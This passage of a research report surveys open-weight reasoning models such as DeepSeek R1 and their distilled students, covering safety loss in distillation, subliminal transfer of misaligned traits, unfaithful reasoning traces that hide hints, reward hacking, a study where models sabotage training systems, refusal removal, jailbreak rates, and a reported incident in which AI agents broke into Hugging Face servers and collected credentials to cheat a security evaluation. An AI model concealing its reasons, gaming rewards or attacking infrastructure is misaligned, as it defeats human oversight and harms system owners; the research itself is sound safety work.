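| Qwen2.5-32B distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained model on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. Distillation also took less compute for anyone who already had the examples. The RL run generated over five million answers, at 512 per step, while distillation used about 800,000 finished solutions, each two or three times.

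RL did even less for smaller models. In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The supplement also reports a better result with Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7B model still scored much higher, at 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

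A student model can't be trained this way until someone has trained the teacher, and none of the six students matched R1 on these tests. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. It left applying RL to the distilled students to other researchers, but expects that doing so would improve them substantially. The published scores are therefore a lower bound on what these weights can do after further training.

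### How few examples are enough

Later projects used far fewer examples than DeepSeek. In the s1 project of early 2025, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions, with traces written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from about 27% to 57%, partly through a method that makes it keep thinking when it would otherwise stop. DeepSeek's 32B student scored higher but was trained on 800 times as many examples.

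Such a small set can't contain much new mathematics. The result fits the view that the starting model already had most of the ability and needed to learn when and how to use it. In the experiments described in the previous section, Cai and colleagues used only 20 borrowed solutions per round of RL.

Training data is hardly an obstacle to copying reasoning from an open-weight model. A thousand reasoning traces of 6,000 tokens each add up to six million tokens, which one person can generate from R1's weights or collect from a hosted service that displays its traces.

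### What the examples left out

R1 received safety training in its last stage of RL. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models.

DeepSeek sampled the reasoning examples from the model after its first round of RL, before adding the safety reward. Any caution R1 learned in its last 400 training steps therefore could not have reached the smaller models through those examples. DeepSeek also kept only correct solutions, which would have removed any refusals to solve a problem.

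Any refusals in the data would have to be among the general examples, some of which DeepSeek reused from the fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3. The general examples make up 22% of all examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because they are much shorter than the others. DeepSeek does not say how many of them are refusals.

The students do refuse some requests, and they seem to have inherited part of this refusal pattern. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from the Llama 8B student's traces and made the Qwen 7B student continue from them. Openings that led the first model to comply or refuse mostly had the same effect on the second. The two students have different starting models, so their shared training data is a plausible explanation for the similarity.

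Distillation can also produce a more cautious student. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B by distilling the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, without any RL stages for the small model. In tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused more readily than the two R1 students. Distillation alone therefore doesn't explain the R1 students' weak refusals. The examples, the starting model and the way the teacher's outputs are used all affect how readily a student refuses.

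### Students compared with their instruction-tuned counterparts

Five of the six students began as base models, which had no refusal training to lose. The 70B student began as a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it is the best of the six for measuring how distillation affects existing safeguards.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this student with Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of harmful tasks. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o rated safe.

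| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench: requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| MITRE: help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Spear phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from, on all four tests, and the gap was by far the largest on misuse of a code interpreter. But Llama 3.3 was already weak on safety, and went along with phishing in 96% of conversations. The gap also varied across AIR-Bench categories, with Llama more than 20 points safer in some, such as security risks, but the student 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

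The student became stricter with harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, refusing 5.2% of them fully or partly, up from 3.2%. When the student and Llama both gave unsafe answers, the student's scored higher on helpfulness to the person asking, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two reward models. In the phishing test, the student scored 1.96 out of 5 for manipulation skills, against 1.61 for Llama. Llama 3.3 itself graded that test, so the difference needs independent confirmation.

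*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), an audit of several reasoning models, reports a much larger drop. On HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, safety scores were 80% for instruction-tuned models and 20% for distilled ones. This comparison is harder to interpret when the distilled model was made from a base model. The instruction-tuned model is then a separate model from the same family, and its extra safety may reflect training that the distilled model never had, rather than training that distillation destroyed. Whatever its cause, the difference in safety matters just as much to someone choosing which of the two to run.

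Kini and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on reasoning traces wrote more toxic text than their instruction-tuned counterparts, with average toxicity scores of 42% against 18% under neutral instructions. Yet the fine-tuned models refused to answer short, harmless questions about ethics 83% of the time, up from 0.5% before the fine-tuning. Refusal rate alone can therefore be a misleading measure of safety.

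Two other studies had different results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six students with the models they were built from. The students were 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content in Chinese, but they gave somewhat fewer harmful responses. The drop in harmful responses may be because the base models rarely refused requests and learned some refusals from DeepSeek's general examples.

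In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with RL on ordinary programming problems, adding background information that might lead them to sabotage the training system, for example by deleting a rival model's files. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote harmful code in 74.4% of these scenarios, while the distilled student, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did so in 27.5%. The student's result comes from a single run because of the compute required. It also concerns what models do unprompted during training, not whether they refuse harmful requests from users.

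The most consistent evidence that distillation weakens safety comes from students that had safety training beforehand. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks alone made such students more likely to comply with harmful requests, across several model families. The effect was stronger with some prompt templates (the fixed text that surrounds each example) than with others.

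### Passing on the teacher's caution

Including the teacher's refusals among the training examples has improved students' safety less than one might expect. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still gave harmful answers after being fine-tuned on safe responses from R1. The researchers read the traces and found that many reached a safe answer through bad reasoning. In some, the model never recognised that the request was harmful, and in others it gave away useful details, such as the components of a poison, before declining. A student trained to imitate every token learns these habits along with the refusal.

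In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, a model learns to recall and apply a written safety policy in its reasoning trace. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested this with a range of teachers and students. The students remained less safe than their teachers, and a more capable teacher did not reliably narrow the gap. The paper attributes part of the gap to the student's base model, whose earlier tendencies still surface in some answers. Sampling several answers and rejecting those most like the base model's made the students safer with little loss of usefulness.

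Further safety training can also help. In the study of DeepSeek models in Chinese contexts, fine-tuning R1 and its six students on safety data raised their accuracy at identifying risky content by 10.72%, without a significant decline in reasoning. So the missing caution results at least partly from what DeepSeek chose to include in the training data. DeepSeek said its aim for the students was to show that distillation works.

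### Subliminal learning

A student model may acquire traits that no reader could find in its training data, unlike refusals and harmful answers, which are visible there. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version published in *Nature*. The team instructed GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite, this student named the teacher's more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

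The same thing happened with computer code instead of numbers. More worryingly, the researchers made a teacher misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers, and it passed this tendency on through numbers even after they removed those with negative associations.

The effect was strongest when teacher and student were the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both begin with weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. For any input, its outputs then shift by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student now takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change in proportion to $J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

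$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts with different weights, its matrix $J$ also differs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A shared starting model helped a great deal but was not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose pre-training they could compare exactly. They counted a run as successful if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. With identical models, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median gain among those runs was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had the same initial weights but had read their pre-training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. When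 they came from two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur with ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the system prompt (the standing instructions) differed between training and testing.

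Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirm the difference but reject the explanation. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 3% of the time if all its weights were trained and 87% of the time if only the smallest possible LoRA add-on was trained. Penalising large changes to a bigger add-on produced similar increases, which suggests that the effect comes from limiting how much the model can change, not from LoRA itself. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait, but needed orders of magnitude more data. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model.

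For R1's students, the risk from this channel looks small, because R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3 and the students on Qwen and Llama. The risk is more relevant to R1 itself, because in the third stage of its training DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on traces from a model trained from that same base. An undesirable trait acquired during the first round of RL could in principle have passed to the new model through 600,000 correct and harmless-looking solutions. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a tendency to deceive.

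Open weights also allow a richer form of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the token it produced. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently and with less training. In their main experiments, the student wrote all the text, so there was no teacher-written text to filter.

### Inherited censorship

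Political attitudes pass to a student model more easily than favourite animals do, because ordinary prose can carry them. In an experiment called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. A language model that has been told what to look for then removes every answer it finds that hints at the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, which readers can often spot once they know about them.

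Student models could learn R1's political tendencies. When Zhou and colleagues asked R1 why purple carrots should not get visas to enter the United States, a nonsense question designed to test for needless refusals, it replied with a statement about the People's Republic of China's commitment to equality. DeepSeek's general examples include factual questions and are predominantly in Chinese and English, so evasive or official-sounding answers could have entered the students' training data. The Qwen students could also have acquired such answers from Qwen itself, since its developer, Alibaba, is subject to Chinese rules. Censorship that appears in the Llama students but not in Llama itself would be better evidence that it came from DeepSeek.

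In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the model now answered questions on these topics and that its reasoning had not become worse, though this was the company's own evaluation. The release is useful to people who want an uncensored model, but it also shows that an outside company can remove a behaviour the developer trained into the weights. Anyone with the weights can try to remove refusals of dangerous requests in the same way.

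### Allegations of distillation from closed models

A smaller model can be trained on a teacher model's written answers, even if the teacher's weights aren't open. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, but outsiders can't check the attribution without the underlying logs.

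DeepSeek's most detailed public statement on the subject is older and concerns OpenAI. The company attributes the OpenAI-written answers in its pre-training data to ordinary web pages, and says in the *Nature* supplement that it did not deliberately add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. This does not establish what any developer may have used in post-training, where distillation has the most effect per example.

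The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much a model learned from its teacher. The s1 project considerably improved a 32-billion-parameter model with only 1,000 traces, so 150,000 could have a large effect. But they could also be test queries or a small part of a much larger dataset.

If a developer trained a student model on a closed model's answers, the student would inherit little of the teacher's protection. The filters and account checks stay on the teacher's servers. The student would learn the teacher's refusals only if the developer included them in the training data, and a developer collecting maths and code answers has little reason to do so.

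Deliberately training an open model to copy a closed model's refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned open models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, which complied with only 3.1% of jailbreaks in the study's tests. The fine-tuned models became easier to jailbreak. They had copied the wording of o1-mini's refusals but not the reasoning that produced them. The paper suggests that they may also have magnified o1-mini's few failures and lost some of their earlier safety training.

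## What open weights let researchers study

A hosted service returns only the text its operator chooses to send. Someone who has the weights can also record and alter the model's internal calculations, have the model continue from an edited reasoning trace, train it further, and keep an exact copy for others to test. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, credit open-weight models with "unique benefits for research and customization", but warn that people can also tamper with them and use them maliciously without oversight.

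Much of this research uses R1's distilled students, which write long traces like R1's but need far less hardware.

### Directions that control reasoning

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes this list to the next layer. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to a behaviour.

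In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the activations of models distilled from R1 that control how those models reason. They gave the models 500 tasks, ranging from formal logic to creative problem-solving, and used GPT-4o to label the passages of each reasoning trace by function. One label was backtracking, in which the model abandons its approach and tries another. On 100 tasks, five models distilled from R1 wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

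For each layer $\ell$, the team computed a candidate direction for backtracking:

$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\bar{a}_\ell(p) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} a_\ell(p)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all traces and $D_+$ is the set of traces that contain backtracking. The term $\bar{a}_\ell(p)$ is the average activation over the backtracking passages in trace $p$ and the token just before each one, and $a_\ell(p)$ is the average over the whole trace. The subtraction removes what the activations share across all kinds of text and leaves what is particular to backtracking.

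The team then estimated how much adding this direction at each layer would change the model's prediction of the next token. The middle layers had the largest effect. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, the team chose layer 29 of 48.

Finally, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 50 new tasks. The model backtracked more when they added the direction and less when they subtracted it. Directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way, and the results held in all three students tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

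The experiment measured how often the model backtracked, but not whether steering improved its answers. The researchers used GPT-4o's labels to find the directions, so the directions depend on what GPT-4o classified as backtracking. They also capped responses at 1,000 tokens, so they mostly saw the early part of reasoning that could have run much longer.

The same technique can find a direction for refusing requests, which people can use to weaken a model's safeguards, as a later section explains.

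### Resampling the trace

The models distilled from R1 backtrack often, but that does not show that backtracking affects their answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual sentences in the reasoning of one of these models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They had the model continue a trace 100 times from just before a sentence, so that it could write something else there, and 100 times from just after it. The sentence mattered if the final answers differed between the two sets.

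Their measure is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is the model's replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without the original. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only replacements with a different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little about whether the sentence was needed.

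Suppose that with the sentence, the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in the rest. Without the sentence, the shares are 30% and 70%. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. The importance would be zero if the sentence made no difference to the answers.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence on the answer than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, making up about a third of all sentences.

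An older method cuts the trace off after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how the answer changes from one sentence to the next. It gives a different result, with calculations mattering most. But a calculation may be the predictable consequence of a plan from much earlier in the trace, and the older method attributes the change in the answer to the calculation alone.

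In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It begins by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the initial zero does not count. As the trace moves towards 20, the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls. At sentence 13, the model sets out to convert the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits. The model then identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, checks its arithmetic, and finds that it had counted the leading zero. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 does not reveal the importance of that sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

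The researchers also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of the text. Some heads concentrated on a few sentences, mainly ones that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. These sentences also tended to have more influence in the resampling test, but the correlation was only 0.22, so the two methods agree on the general pattern but much less on individual sentences. The sample was only 20 traces from one kind of problem.

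A sentence's influence can be hard to measure because the model may express the same idea again later. If it does, the answer stays the same and the idea looks unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that compares the original only with continuations in which the idea never returns.

Resampling can also show when a model's refusal is determined. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated up to five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each trace. Fixing the trace made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse, so refusal was not fully determined before the reasoning began.

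They then resampled traces sentence by sentence, using 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended heavily on the trace. In the Llama 8B model distilled from R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, when the first sentence described the model as "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the model complied in almost every continuation. When the first sentence instead said that someone was asking how to do it, the model refused in all 15 continuations.

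### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

Researchers call a trace faithful if it states what actually led to the answer. A trace can affect the answer and still be unfaithful if it leaves out something else that drove the answer. People who want to detect bad behaviour by reading traces need to know how often traces are faithful. R1's training gives some reason to doubt that its traces are, since the accuracy reward did not depend on the trace and DeepSeek rewrote some of the cold-start traces for style.

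The usual test relies on hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found rates of 39% for R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace's length was not evidence that it was complete. When RL taught models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

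These rates are low, but ordinary chat models may do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

Young extended the test to 12 newer and older models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had obtained it by breaking into the answer key. Across 41,832 runs, a text hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times.

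Young classified these cases in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for phrases indicating this, and three language models judged the cases where it found none. The last column of the table, from a companion paper, gives the share of hint-following cases in which the trace contained words related to the hint but the final answer did not.

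| Model | Faithful, Claude judge (%) | Faithful, phrase search and panel (%) | In trace but not in answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 19.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | 43.7 |
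| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 32.6 |
| All 12 models | 69.7 | 82.6 | 55.4 |

Young calls all 12 models open-weight but lists the size of ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed, which is odd because anyone with a model's weights can count them.

The results depend heavily on the classification method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other on the same responses. The phrase search counted a mention of the professor as faithful, while the Claude judge also required the answer to depend on the hint. Young had no human-labelled cases to show which method was more accurate. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because a model that is unsure of an answer can change it for other reasons. A trace that did not mention the hint would then be wrongly counted as unfaithful.

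The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models under one method than for measuring how faithful a trace is. Model size was a poor predictor of faithfulness. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their scores from the Claude judge differed by 25 points.

A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answer. R1 switched to the hinted answer in about 41% of runs with a hint, and the Claude judge found no acknowledgement in a quarter of those cases. R1 therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 10% of hinted runs. The figure is about 14% for Qwen3.5-27B. MiniMax-M2.5's faithfulness rate is only five points higher than Qwen's, but its figure is about 5% because hints changed its answers less than half as often.

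Acknowledgment in the traces was most common for the stolen answer key, at 79.4% of cases, and least common for the model's supposed earlier answer, at 35.5%. The higher figure may overstate how well traces reveal rule-breaking, because the hint included the phrase "unauthorized access", which made the problem hard to miss. The rate of under 2% that Chen and colleagues found after RL is a better guide to what happens when training rewards the model for exploiting a flaw. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

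Readers who see only the final answer miss much more than those who also see the reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched traces and answers separately for words related to each hint. In 55.4% of cases where the model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 hint-following answers contained any of these words, while R1's answers usually contained them when its traces did.

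The gap between traces and answers does not necessarily mean the models were hiding anything. An answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and nobody asked the models to list their influences. The true gap could also be smaller, because the search terms included common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which a long trace may contain for unrelated reasons.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for reasons that its text leaves out. Young describes "Reasoning Theater", 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues that used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations. They found that models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. This is compatible with *Thought Anchors*, because Bogdan and colleagues picked problems the model found difficult and left out the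 part of each trace after the answer had stopped changing. Models may use written reasoning to work out the answer to hard problems, but mostly not to easy ones.

### A version that stays the same

Young's rate for R1, 74.8%, is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young offers three explanations: his hints were more explicit, his judging criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the R1 he tested may have changed. He accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host them, rather than running the weights himself.

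Open weights make the third explanation easy to rule out. DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025, and a host could switch to the new version without changing the name. A researcher who keeps the original files can run both sets of hints on the same model and score the results with the same judge, so any remaining difference would come from the hints. With a closed model, researchers can do this only while the developer keeps the old version available.

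A fixed version also lets researchers build on one another's work. Venhoff's and Bogdan's teams studied the same 14-billion-parameter student model, so it is reasonable to connect their findings. Venhoff's team found a direction that makes the model backtrack, and Bogdan's team found that its backtracking sentences tend to influence the answer. The next experiment could test whether steering the model towards backtracking corrects reasoning that would otherwise lead to a wrong answer.

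### Training the model further

Researchers who have a model's weights can train two copies of it differently in one respect and compare the results. For example, in a study of subliminal learning, Feng and colleagues trained copies of a student model on identical data with different methods, so the difference in how strongly the copies picked up the teacher's preference had to come from the training method.

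Developers of closed models can offer fine-tuning as a service, but they choose which methods and data to allow. They might not let researchers train harmful behaviour into a model to study it, which is a kind of research that a later section describes.

Researchers can also test possible remedies by training a model further. Young cites work in which Wang and colleagues narrowed the gap between a model's stated and actual reasoning by rewarding consistency between its reasoning and its answer during fine-tuning.

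Researchers have also used further training to check DeepSeek's claims. Soon after R1's release, media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek had trained the model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Other laboratories then tried DeepSeek's recipe. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that these replications suggested the recipe was good enough without them.

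### The peer review of R1

Tunstall was one of the referees for DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. By the time the paper was published, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, so the review came too late to influence the decision to release it.

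In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details on training data and safety and toned down language that made the model sound human, according to Scientific American. It also disclosed the cost of training for the first time, in the supplement. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The referees still had to rely partly on DeepSeek's word, because the company did not publish the training data. Outsiders could test the finished model more directly. Sun and her colleagues ran R1 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, and found that it offered one of the best balances of ability and cost, though it was not the most accurate model.

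The paper remained in dispute after peer review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature site, is by a writer who had published a critical review of the study's methodological rigour, ethical governance and scientific claims.

### Hugging Face's investigation of an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its systems. AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agents then collected login credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had carried out the attack to find secret information that would help them cheat in a security evaluation.

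Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the incident from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried using leading closed models through their APIs, which required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as among the models that blocked the work.

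Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It used the model to establish the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials left its systems.

Hugging Face recommends that other companies prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could let verified investigators use their models with looser filters, but the investigators would still have to send sensitive data to another company. The disclosure does not report how accurate GLM-5.2's reconstruction was. Hugging Face also has an interest in its recommendation because its business is built around sharing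 open models.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in a letter that July, saying that open weights strengthen defence and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. A few days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely. The Hugging Face case supports the companies on defence, but provides little evidence about whether access to weights leads to better safeguards.

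### The limits of this research

Most developers publish the finished weights without the training data, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3.2-Speciale. A researcher can find that R1 leaves out a hint, but cannot search its training examples for the cause. AI2 publishes the data and code for its OLMo models as well as the weights. In Young's tests, faithfulness as measured by the Claude judge was 81.0% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and 56.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Researchers could look for an explanation of that difference in the models' training data.

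Developers also usually don't release intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. DeepSeek published R1-Zero and R1 but not the models from the stages in between. Researchers can compare the two, but they cannot tell whether a difference in faithfulness comes from the rewritten cold-start traces, the later fine-tuning or the final round of RL. To study how a behaviour develops, they generally have to train their own smaller model.

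Resampling experiments on the largest models take a lot of computation. Bogdan and colleagues' design uses about 100 continuations from each sentence in 20 traces of about 144 sentences each, or some 290,000 continuations. If the average continuation was half the length of a full trace, that is roughly 600 million tokens. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, while the distilled model they studied has 14 billion, so the same experiment on R1 would take more than two and a half times as much computation. It would also need a server that can hold all 671 billion of R1's weights.

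Researchers therefore tend to work with small distilled models, whose behaviour may differ from that of large models trained with RL. For example, R1's Llama 8B student often settled whether to refuse in its first sentence, but when Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the same test on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with RL, the decision formed gradually over the trace. RL may not be the reason for the difference, because the two models also come from different developers and only gpt-oss-20b had documented safety training. Still, the result shows that a finding about one of R1's students may not hold for another reasoning model. It may not hold for R1 either, since R1 learned its final caution in a stage of RL that the students never had.

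## How the released models respond to harmful requests

When someone downloads an open reasoning model and runs it unchanged, its refusals are the only protection against harmful requests. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without a filter gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the questions, and to 86% when DeepSeek added a jailbreak. Some newer open models resist jailbreaks much better but still answer many sensitive biology questions.

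### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek reports its tests in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a refusal. A safe response had to address the question and point out the risks. DeepSeek counted bare refusals separately because it prefers a useful warning to a refusal. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels more than 95% of the time.

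For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined the same questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives the percentage of responses in each class, with DeepSeek's filter switched off.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreak | Refused with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
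| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

The figures for the three closed models include any filters their providers apply, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for R1 without a filter. DeepSeek suspects that a strict filter explains o1's high refusal rate. With DeepSeek's filter on, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 4.3%, lower than that of any closed model in the table. So these results can't show whether R1 would respond less cautiously than o1 if both ran without filters.

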